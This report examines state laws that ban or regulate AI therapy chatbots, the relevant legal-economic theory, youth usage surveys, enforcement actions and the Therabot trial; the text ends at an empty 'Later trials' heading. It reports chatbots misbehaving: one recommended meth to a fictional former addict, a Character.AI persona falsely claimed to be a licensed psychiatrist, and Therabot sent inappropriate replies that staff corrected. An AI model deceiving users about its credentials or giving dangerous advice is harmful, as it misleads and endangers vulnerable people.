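# Banning AI from Sensitive Roles or Regulating Its Conduct: Therapy Laws, the EU AI Act, and Drug and Device Precedents

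## Forbidding a role and imposing duties: the basic terms

Governments worried about AI in sensitive work such as psychotherapy have two main options. They can forbid AI to do the work, or allow it and impose duties on the company that supplies it. Since 2025, US states have enacted both types of law for chatbots that people consult when they feel anxious, lonely or suicidal. The European Union's AI Act also combines prohibitions with duties, and regulators of drugs and medical devices faced the same choice long before chatbots existed.

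Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot, one sold for any use from homework to recipes, that she has felt worthless for weeks and wants help getting through it. What the chatbot's operator (the company that makes it available to her) must do depends on which of four kinds of rule applies.

A role ban forbids AI to perform a function, here psychotherapy. The operator has to keep its chatbot from treating a user, and cannot defend a violation by proving that the treatment would have helped her. The chatbot can presumably still reply kindly and give her the number of a clinic, but the operator must work out where, between sympathy and a structured course of therapy, the ban begins to apply.

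A title rule is much narrower. It forbids a company to present AI as a licensed professional but does not restrict what the AI discusses. A chatbot can spend an hour on a user's sleep and self-reproach as long as it does not claim to be a psychologist. Tennessee has had such a law since July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's survey, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A duty rule allows a chatbot to operate if its operator meets certain requirements. US laws commonly require the operator to tell the user that she is talking to AI (the disclosure duty), recognise signs that she may be in crisis (the detection duty), and, if it detects such signs, direct her to human help such as the 988 lifeline (the referral duty). An operator can meet all three duties even if its chatbot gives the user poor advice.

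Premarket authorization is a regulator's permission to sell a product, which the maker must win with evidence before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for some medical devices. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may therefore have to produce trial results first. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot makes no such claim, so the woman's conversation would probably not be covered.

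Legislatures seldom use only a role ban or only conduct duties. Nevada bars companies from offering AI that would deliver mental health care, which is a role ban, and also forbids AI to pose as a licensed clinician. New York imposes disclosure, detection and referral duties for companion chatbots, which are built or used for continuing, humanlike emotional conversation, and its legislature is considering a role ban in a separate bill. *Common Chatbot Provisions February 2026* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorts state and federal chatbot laws and bills under six headings. One heading covers limits on AI therapy, bans on posing as a professional and requirements for professional oversight, and another covers crisis detection. One Hawaii bill appears under both public reporting and posing as a professional.

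### Rules, standards and liability

Two distinctions from the economics of law help in comparing these tools. Kaplow (1992) draws the first in *Rules Versus Standards*, using "rule" more narrowly than the four labels above do. Here a rule is a command whose content the lawmaker settles before anyone acts. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or agency judges what someone did. For example, "Remind the user every three hours that this is AI" is a rule, and New York has a very similar one, while "Take reasonable care with users in crisis" is a standard.

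Rules usually take more work to write than standards, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because people must guess how a judge will read them and the judge must then interpret them in each case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can easily find out what that is. Since the lawmaker drafts a rule once and everyone saves effort on each later decision, a rule suits conduct that recurs often in much the same form. Chatbots have millions of conversations with distressed people, but those conversations vary widely. The three-hour reminder is easy to obey and check, but it does nothing further for someone who sends one desperate message and closes the app. A standard of reasonable care could cover that case, though the operator may learn only in court what reasonable care required.

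A ban on AI acting as a therapist is a clear rule only if the legislature has defined therapy well enough for an operator to know beforehand which conversations count. Otherwise, enforcers supply the definition later and the ban works as a standard, even if it fits in a single sentence. Kaplow distinguishes a law's simplicity from when its content is decided, and the drafting of therapy laws is a good reason to do the same.

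The second distinction is between regulation, which constrains conduct before any harm occurs, and liability, which makes the injurer pay afterward. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm in full, whether they would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

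For chatbots, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. The operator has the conversation logs and the model, and a legislature has neither, which favors liability. A large AI company can pay a heavy judgment, but a two-person startup with a therapy app may not be able to, which favors regulation. The chance of a suit also matters. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that if injurers have to pay in only a fraction *q* of cases, a court must set damages at *h*/*q*, where *h* is the harm, to give them the right incentive. If one case in four reaches judgment, damages must be four times the harm. A liability system incurs administrative costs only when something has gone wrong, but those costs are steep. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

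The same work shows that under a negligence rule a company takes the right amount of care but does too much of the activity, which bears directly on bans and duties. Let *x* be what the company spends on care each time it carries on the activity, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The best level of spending for society, *x\**, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum and chooses *x\**. A company that must pay only when it is negligent also chooses *x\**, provided that courts set the required care at that level. But it then pays only *x\** each time it carries on the activity, while the cost to society is *x\** + *p*(*x\**)*h*, so it carries on the activity more than it would if it had to pay for the harm.

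A duty rule with no liability behind it has the same gap. An operator that has met its duties to disclose, detect and refer has no legal reason to ask whether some of these conversations should take place. A role ban closes the gap by prohibiting the activity entirely, which also gives up whatever good the conversations did. How much good that is, and how much harm remains after reasonable care, are empirical questions that the model leaves open.

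A state can also combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds, in a formal model, that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little and injurers too often escape paying. Oregon does roughly this in its companion chatbot law, which takes effect in January 2027. The law imposes disclosure, detection and referral duties and adds a private right of action, so individuals as well as officials can sue, for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick. Utah instead links the two through an affirmative defense, which lets a company escape liability if it proves that it took specified precautions.

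### Why therapy became the test case

States legislated early on AI in therapy in part because they already regulated therapy. They license psychologists, counselors and social workers, decide what people without a license may not do, and have boards and agencies to enforce these rules. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) notes that federal action cannot displace that authority over clinical practice. A legislature that wanted to act on AI when Congress had not could extend an existing licensing law.

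The shortage of clinicians made the question pressing, and it supports both sides. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) cites federal figures showing that 40% of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. A ban on AI therapy may remove the only help available to these teenagers, but it may also protect them from a bad substitute, since they have no clinician to notice if a chatbot harms them. A survey researcher quoted in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) said that chatbots may help fill the gap if their advice is sound.

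Many young people already ask AI for help with their feelings. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, and 13.1% said they had asked generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Aldhalimi cites this figure. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025 and found 19.2%, which would be about 8.2 million young Americans.

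Part of the rise may be due to the later questionnaire, which added "stressed" to the list of feelings. Regular use seems hardly to have changed. Among those who had sought such advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second. That works out to 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, so the growth appears to come from people who try a chatbot once or occasionally.

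McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of the users had told nobody. This makes liability harder to rely on, because parents who never knew about the chatbot are unlikely to sue its operator. Among respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had also asked a chatbot, well above the average, so the users were not mainly people without access to care.

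A much larger survey in England found far less use but a similar result on that last point. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students had turned to chatbots for this purpose, and that nearly all of those who had were also getting help from friends, family or services. Age does not explain the gap between the countries, because even among the 12-to-14-year-olds in the US sample, 23 of 229 (10%) had used a chatbot this way. Differences in the survey questions may explain much of the gap.

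Estimates for adults vary at least as much, partly because they measure different groups. The health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 16% of all US adults had sought mental health information from AI in the past year. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives a range of 3% to 70% for published estimates among AI users. These estimates are all rough. The finding about severe distress matters more for the law than any exact figure, because it suggests that the people at greatest risk are also among the most likely to use AI for mental health help.

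### What the states have done

Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues made the broadest count of state activity in *Governing AI in Mental Health* (*JMIR Mental Health*, October 2025). They searched all 50 states for bills introduced from January 2022 to May 19, 2025, reviewed 793, and kept 143 after removing duplicates and irrelevant bills. Only 28 of the 143 mentioned mental health explicitly; the other 115 were broader bills on AI, health care or data that would affect it. Twenty of the 143 had become law, in 11 states, and only three of those laws mentioned mental health explicitly.

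Legislators combine several kinds of provisions. Of the 143 bills, 33 required operators to disclose that the user was dealing with AI, 8 required a plan for suicidal users or threats, 6 restricted AI from posing as a clinician, and 30 gave individuals a right to sue. Another 34 called for some review before launch, but this category includes filing a risk assessment, which is far less demanding than FDA authorization. Shumate and colleagues coded the bills by 25 topics, none of which is a ban on AI therapy as such. Their search closed shortly before Nevada's ban took effect in July 2025 and Illinois enacted its own in August.

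Aldhalimi studied those two states along with Utah and New York, and sorted their laws by whom they hold responsible. Clinical governance laws treat psychotherapy as a protected professional activity and make clinicians accountable for their use of AI. Consumer protection laws treat the chatbot as a product and make its developers and sellers accountable. Hybrid laws combine elements of both.

| Law | Aldhalimi's category | Enforcer | Maximum civil penalty |
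|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Clinical governance | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation |
| Utah HB 452 | Consumer protection | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | Hybrid, in one statute | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards for clinicians | $15,000 per violation (products) |
| New York companion law | Hybrid, consumer half | Attorney general | $15,000 per day |
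| New York S8484 (pending in July 2026) | Hybrid, clinical half | Commissioner of education | $50,000 per violation |

This sorting identifies who must answer for a violation, whereas the four kinds of rule, such as "role ban" and "duty rule," describe what the law demands. Aldhalimi classifies Illinois as a clinical governance state, while Gluck and Fryc list the same statute among limits on therapy delivered by AI, and both descriptions can be right. The choice of enforcer also affects what expertise is available. A consumer protection office knows how to spot a deceptive advertisement but may have no one who can judge whether a chatbot handled a suicidal user competently. Members of a licensing board know therapy but may not be able to assess software.

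Aldhalimi's main objection is that each approach leaves part of the field open. Consumer protection laws do not test whether a product is clinically safe, and a law aimed at clinicians does little for a patient who uses a chatbot at home. Shumate and colleagues worry that if a developer can avoid a statute by calling its product a wellness tool or a companion, the law will restrain the licensed professionals most likely to use AI responsibly and miss the products that prompted it. The usage surveys make this a practical concern. McBain and colleagues did not ask which chatbots their respondents had used, but the examples they gave respondents were ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI, none of which is sold as therapy.

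## The state laws that bar AI from providing therapy

Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont bar AI from acting as a therapist. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists seven states, but five is probably more accurate. The list includes Tennessee, which only forbids AI to pose as a mental health professional. Colorado's bill began as a ban, but the final law places a similar restriction on companies. Nevada's ban took effect first, but the 2026 statutes repeat much of Illinois's wording, so the Illinois text is the most useful one to read closely.

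### The Illinois act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. Both chambers had passed it unanimously, as Southern Illinois Now reported.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has two main prohibitions. The first bars any individual, corporation or entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence," unless a licensed professional conducts it. This applies to app companies and unlicensed people alike. The law firm's note *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (Orrick, 2025) advises companies that employ health coaches to check that the coaching does not amount to therapy. The second prohibition limits what licensed professionals may let AI do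 in their own practices.

Therapy here means services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. "Improve" is broad and might cover a meditation course. Representative Bob Morgan, one of the sponsors, said residents would still have their relaxation and calming apps, so he presumably read the word more narrowly.

The act separately defines "therapeutic communication" as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioral concerns. Its examples include drawing up treatment plans and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The act therefore bars a psychologist from setting up an after-hours chatbot that answers a client's anxious message with a few kind sentences. But this definition matters only for the act's rules on professionals.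 The clause that binds companies depends on the word "therapy", and a court would not have to treat every kind sentence from a consumer chatbot as therapy.

Professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics, and for supplementary support, including keeping therapy notes, finding outside resources for a client and analyzing anonymized data on progress. They remain fully responsible for what the AI produces. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the professional must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later. A therapist who types notes from memory and has AI tidy them apparently does not need the client's consent.

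Besides therapeutic communication, professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans without their review and approval, or "detect emotions or mental states." The last ban is the strangest because, unlike the one on treatment plans, it has no exception for output that a professional reviews. If note-taking software flagged passages in which a client sounded hopeless, a psychologist would seemingly have to turn that feature off, even though it might catch a suicide risk that a tired human had missed. New York requires the operators of companion chatbots to look for signs of that risk. (The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition too, but in workplaces and schools.) Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont left the clause out of their laws, and Colorado expressly allows software for mood rating scales and symptom tracking.

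The act exempts religious counseling and peer support. A chatbot cannot qualify as peer support, because the act reserves that term for individuals with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. The exemption most useful to a software company covers publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy."

After a hearing, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether violations are counted per user, per conversation or per day on the market. For an app with thousands of users, the counting method could determine whether the penalties are minor or enough to bankrupt the company. The act gives individuals no right to sue.

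### Nevada's rule for AI providers

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, directly regulates the "artificial intelligence provider", meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI system, whereas Illinois regulates therapy and mentions AI as one way of delivering it. A provider may not offer Nevadans a system "specifically programmed" to give what would be professional mental or behavioral health care if a human gave it. A provider also may not state or imply that its system can give such care, or that an avatar within it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. The Division of Public and Behavioral Health can sue for up to $15,000 per violation.

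Nevada is also stricter with clinicians. They may not use AI "in connection with" care they give directly to a patient, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes, and they must personally check any summary the AI writes. The law has no consent procedure because it permits so little use of AI. It covers psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, counselors and their trainees, and a breach is unprofessional conduct for which they can lose their licenses. The state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada, seems to read the rule more loosely than the text allows. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, it tells members that licensed humans must perform therapy, assessment and diagnosis but may still use AI tools to assist with these tasks.

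Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. But the Legislature also told the Department of Education to write a policy for staff who use AI while counseling pupils, including a way to examine the AI's accuracy and effectiveness. A school psychologist may eventually be allowed to use AI in ways that a psychologist in private practice cannot. The Division, which enforces the ban, must also publish recommended practices for people who use AI when seeking mental health care.

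### Two complaints about Illinois, and how other states drafted around them

Aldhalimi criticizes the Illinois act for leaving out physicians. The act's definition of a licensed professional ends with the words "except for a physician," so if a psychologist and a psychiatrist use the same AI tool with the same patient, only the psychologist risks a penalty. Read literally, the act may also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, since only a "licensed professional" may offer it, though legislators almost certainly did not intend this.

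Aldhalimi also objects that Illinois's law makes no exception for tools that the FDA regulates as medical devices. A company could get FDA authorization for a depression treatment and still have the same legal status as a company that had tested nothing. Nevada's law covers psychiatrists, but its text has no exception for FDA-authorized tools either.

Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist whose Dartmouth lab developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, noted that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective (Associated Press story, carried by Fortune, 2025, and Newsday). Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the ban could keep a safe and effective treatment from residents.

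Regulators and advocates told the AP they were open to changes, and the four legislatures that acted in 2026 made several.

| State | In force | What companies may not do | Physicians covered? | FDA-authorized tools | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | No | No exception | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
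| Nevada | July 1, 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed for care, or claim that AI provides it | Psychiatrists | No exception | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards |
| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | Offer or advertise mental health services without a professional | Yes | Allowed if a professional prescribes or recommends them | Attorney general; private suits; licensing bodies |
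| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | Psychiatrists | Exempt | Executive Office of Health and Human Services |
| Maine | July 2026 | Offer or advertise AI therapy without a licensed professional | Apparently | Exception for tools with federal health authorization | Unfair trade practices law; licensing boards |
| Colorado | August 12, 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed professional | Probably | Exempt only if they do not treat disorders | Consumer protection law; licensing boards |

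Vermont addressed both of Aldhalimi's complaints. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts physicians as mental health professionals and lets any mental health professional use an FDA-authorized product. It also allows AI services in studies approved by an ethics board. Both private parties and the attorney general can sue a company under the state's Consumer Protection Act. By January 15, 2027, an advisory council must report on how mental health professionals use AI and recommend legislation.

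Rhode Island kept Illinois's bar on companies almost word for word but loosened the rules for clinicians considerably. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), AI may communicate therapeutically with a patient whom a clinician has agreed to treat, if the patient consents and the clinician keeps "reasonable therapeutic oversight." That would allow a psychologist to prescribe a chatbot for use between sessions. The law took effect on June 22, 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) instead lists January 1, 2027, which is the effective date of the state's separate law on companion chatbots.

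The act's weak point is enforcement. The Executive Office of Health and Human Services may investigate any violation and write regulations, but the act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. A company that sold an AI therapist in Rhode Island would be breaking the law but would face no fine under it, although the state might be able to use another statute against the company.

Maine's governor signed the state's law on April 13, 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Orrick gives July 14 as the effective date, while Becker's Behavioral Health gives July 29. The law puts the limits on clinicians in the separate licensing chapters for their professions and makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. It exempts approved research and any tools that the US Department of Health and Human Services,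 which includes the FDA, has authorized. The state's medical licensing board proposed wording to the Legislature for "a person licensed under this chapter," which suggests that the law covers physicians.

Colorado's law differs from those of the other states. The bill as introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026), would have made it unlawful for anyone to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted text, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits this clause. It bars a company from suggesting that its AI provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a licensed professional, or keeps conversations confidential as a therapist must. A company that makes none of these claims can let its chatbot discuss whatever users bring up. For companies, the law is therefore a rule about how they may describe their AI, with a privacy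 clause added, although Becker's Behavioral Health calls it a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots.

Colorado's clinicians face tighter limits. They may let AI talk therapeutically with a client only while they take part in real time, so a chatbot for use between sessions is not allowed unless it stays within the exemption for wellness tools. They also may not turn a client away for refusing to let AI record the session. FDA-authorized tools are exempt only if they do not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders" and if they disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A chatbot that the FDA had authorized to treat depression would therefore fail the first condition.

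All four states also exempt research, which meets part of Jacobson's objection, since developers can gather evidence without breaking the law. But a research exemption does not by itself give developers a way to market a product that tests well. Rhode Island, Vermont and probably Maine provide one through federal authorization.

In an American Psychological Association survey of 1,742 psychologists, 56% had used AI to assist their practice at least once in the previous year. Aldhalimi also points out that hospitals and clinics often choose the records software, and clinicians may not know which AI tools it contains. Illinois still makes the professional fully responsible for all outputs. Rhode Island limits that responsibility to clinical judgment and oversight, and excludes the vendor's design and algorithms. Colorado similarly relieves clinicians of liability for defects that are the developer's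 fault.

### Why supporters want a licensed human

Supporters usually argue first that untested products can cause harm. When Illinois announced its law, officials cited a news report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. Senator Lori Urso, who sponsored the Rhode Island law, argued in *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026) that AI systems often operate in ways "inconsistent with professional standards." Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told AP that chatbots rooted in science, with expert input and human monitoring, could help people before they reach a crisis, but "that's not what's on the commercial market currently."

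Critics reply that there are too few therapists, so a ban leaves people with nothing. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, rejected this argument. He told AP that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that offering a bot to people with serious mental illness or suicidal thoughts because of a workforce shortage was "such a privileged position." His point is partly about fairness, because if chatbots become the standard response to the shortage, poorer patients will get chatbots while richer ones see clinicians.

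The argument that these products are untested can justify a ban only temporarily, as some supporters' own words imply. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department, told AP that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now." If AI became able to replicate them, this reason for the ban would no longer apply, but the ban would remain in force until the legislature repealed it.

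Accountability is a better argument for these laws because it does not depend on how good the AI is. A licensed therapist has met a standard of training, owes duties to the patient, and can lose the right to practice. Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, told legislators that therapeutic decisions depend on a professional's "training, experience, judgment, and ethical decision making," according to the Sun Journal. Supporters also told the Maine Legislature that extending the existing system of professional accountability was simpler than building a new one. Beth Bixby, who runs Tides Family Services in Rhode Island, thought barring AI from providing therapy was especially important for young people in the juvenile justice and child welfare systems, whose care depends on trust and family engagement.

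A state could also make someone answerable without requiring a license, though, by holding the company liable for what its chatbot does. Supporters of the laws must therefore also argue that suing a company after a death is a poor substitute for a professional who might have prevented it. That argument is plausible for a patient who would otherwise see a therapist, but much less plausible for someone who would otherwise see nobody.

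*Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the announcement from the state regulator, IDFPR, also lists "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among the law's benefits. The department developed the act with legislators and the Illinois chapter of the social workers' association, whose members stand to gain from it. This interest in jobs is a reason to check the supporters' other arguments, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

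So many patients go untreated that it is not obvious whose job a chatbot would take. The jobs argument makes more sense as a worry about employers and insurers. In 2024, experts warned Illinois legislators against the idea that AI could be "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care." A clinic that accepted that idea might replace staff whom its patients still needed.

Some of the concerns behind these laws would justify only a narrower rule. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that nobody should be able to open the ChatGPT store and find a "licensed" therapy bot. A rule against presenting AI as a licensed therapist would address that concern.

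### The same conversation under another label

The main objection to these laws is that they cover products sold as therapy but not general-purpose chatbots that do the same thing. The earlier example of the woman who has felt worthless for weeks can also test this objection.

Suppose a company offers an app called an AI therapist that takes users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. The company breaks the law in both Illinois and Nevada. If it only renames the app a self-care companion, it can argue in Illinois that it offers self-help and does not purport to offer therapy, although it is unclear whether an interactive chatbot counts as "materials" or "educational resources." The new name helps less in Nevada, because the state's self-help exception protects what a company states about its product, but the company has still specifically programmed a system to provide care.

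Finally, suppose she types the same words into ChatGPT and gets the same exercises. OpenAI built ChatGPT for almost any task, so Nevada would struggle to prove that the company had "specifically programmed" it for mental health care. In Illinois, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI provides a service to improve her mental health when she chose the subject. Vermont's definition covers services that work through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions," meaning final determinations about diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that comforts and advises her without making such a determination might fall outside that definition.

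Supporters of these bans have sometimes disagreed about which AI products they target. Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said the bill would keep chatbots "such as ChatGPT" from replacing therapists. But according to testimony to the Maine Legislature in favor of the same bill, the ban referred specifically to AI therapy apps of the type found in app stores. In Virginia, a legislator named Maldonado proposed a bill modeled on the Illinois law and pointed to recent suicides by teenagers. Those teenagers had been using nontherapeutic chatbots, according to *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*, on the Ohio House's website. Their deaths are a strong reason to regulate such chatbots, but a ban on AI therapy might not have applied to the chatbots these teenagers used.

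Companies' responses in 2025 support the objection, at least on a small scale. The therapy app Ash blocked new users in Illinois and showed people who downloaded it there a message asking them to write to their legislators. The message complained that the law shut out Ash but left the unregulated chatbots that legislators had meant to restrict "free to cause harm," Newsday reported. Ash had an obvious interest in making that argument, and its spokesperson did not respond to AP's requests for an interview.

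Earkick kept its chatbot available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the law "very muddy." The company had at first avoided the word "therapist," then adopted it after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped such language again, and its website replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care." AP reported this change in wording but no change in what the chatbot did. Stephan maintained that the company was not diagnosing anyone.

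The change of wording still has some value, because a person who searches for a therapist and finds an "AI counselor" may take it for a substitute and stop looking. Someone who downloads a self-care app is less likely to make that mistake. But a rule on titles alone would secure this benefit. A role ban also removes products such as Ash, and whether that helps depends on where their users go. The ban works if they go to a clinician, but they may instead turn to ChatGPT, which was not designed for mental health support. AP did not report how many users Ash turned away or what they did next. The surveys of young people make a move to ChatGPT plausible, since general-purpose and companion chatbots were already the ones they knew.

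Two states have companion chatbot laws that address conversations a therapy ban misses. Rhode Island passed its law alongside its therapy law, and New York already had one. Under Rhode Island's rules for clinicians, if a client mentions using AI on their own initiative, the professional may offer guidance about it and must discuss the risks and monitor the client's safety. Nixon Peabody expects this to be hard to carry out because the statute does not define adequate monitoring. A therapist who sees a client for an hour a week has no obvious way to monitor the client's AI use between sessions.

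### Enforcement under older laws

*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how two states with no AI therapy statute have used existing laws against chatbot companies. One is Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio in August 2025. Both services let people talk to custom-built AI characters. Paxton demanded internal records to find out whether the companies had deceptively marketed these services as mental health tools, in breach of consumer protection law.

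In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave a license number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. The state wants a court order to stop the company's characters from acting as medical providers. After a delay, Character.AI had until September 1 to respond.

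Lopopolo concludes that existing laws may be the fastest way to hold these companies to account, since nearly every state could copy Pennsylvania. That seems right for a false claim to be a psychiatrist, and it makes the new statutes' rules on titles look less necessary. Nevada's version could be harder to use against a character like "Emilie" because it applies only when a provider "knowingly" causes or programs its AI to make the claim, and a company that lets users build their own characters could deny knowing what each of them says. But neither old law does much about a chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice without ever claiming a license. Pennsylvania's case depends on the false claim "Emilie" made, and most people who confide in a chatbot know that it is not a doctor.

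## What trials and safety tests show about AI in therapy

Supporters of the state bans argue that AI therapy is untested and that AI cannot do a therapist's work. Since early 2025, researchers have been checking both claims. They run clinical trials to measure whether users' symptoms improve, and safety tests in which they send chatbots difficult messages, such as ones suggesting that the user is suicidal, and grade the replies. Most of the trials study products built for mental health, while most of the safety tests use general-purpose models, so good results in the trials and bad results in the tests need not contradict each other.

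### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson's group at Dartmouth published the first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot in March 2025, a few months before the first two bans took effect. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to Therabot, a language model fine-tuned on expert-prepared therapy dialogues, and put 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more. On average they sent it 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

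The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, scores fell by 6.13 points among Therabot users after four weeks and by 2.63 among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The average user therefore improved by more than the five points that the researchers count as clinically meaningful, but at four weeks people on the waiting list had improved by over two-fifths as much. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These appear to be changes from the users' starting scores, so they overstate what Therabot added.

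At four weeks, people who used Therabot had improved more than people on a waiting list, by about 0.8 standard deviations for both anxiety and worries about weight. That is a large effect by the usual convention, but the estimates were imprecise, with a margin of error for anxiety that ran from 0.38 to 1.30.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting no treatment, while Therabot users had daily prompts and something to do, and both groups rated their own symptoms. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active alternative and against in-person therapy. But many people would otherwise get no care, and for them waiting is the realistic alternative. Jacobson estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The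 trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so its results can't help a patient with access to both choose between them.

The sample also limits what readers can conclude from the result. About 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and around 27% were already receiving other treatment. People who answer an advertisement for a chatbot study also probably like chatbots more than most patients do.

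Staff read all of Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. These 28 contacts, spread over about 100 active users, probably had little effect on the average depression score, so any benefit can be attributed mostly to the chatbot. The safety record, however, reflects the work of both the chatbot and the staff. Thirteen corrections in roughly 26,000 messages is about one in 2,000. At that rate, if a million people used Therabot as heavily with nobody checking, they would receive about 130,000 inappropriate replies.

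Jacobson's team does not recommend using Therabot without a clinician's oversight and warns that generative AI can become dangerous to unsupervised users in crisis. In July 2026 Therabot was still in beta testing, with further trials under way or in preparation. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, had by then founded a company to bring it to market.

### Later trials

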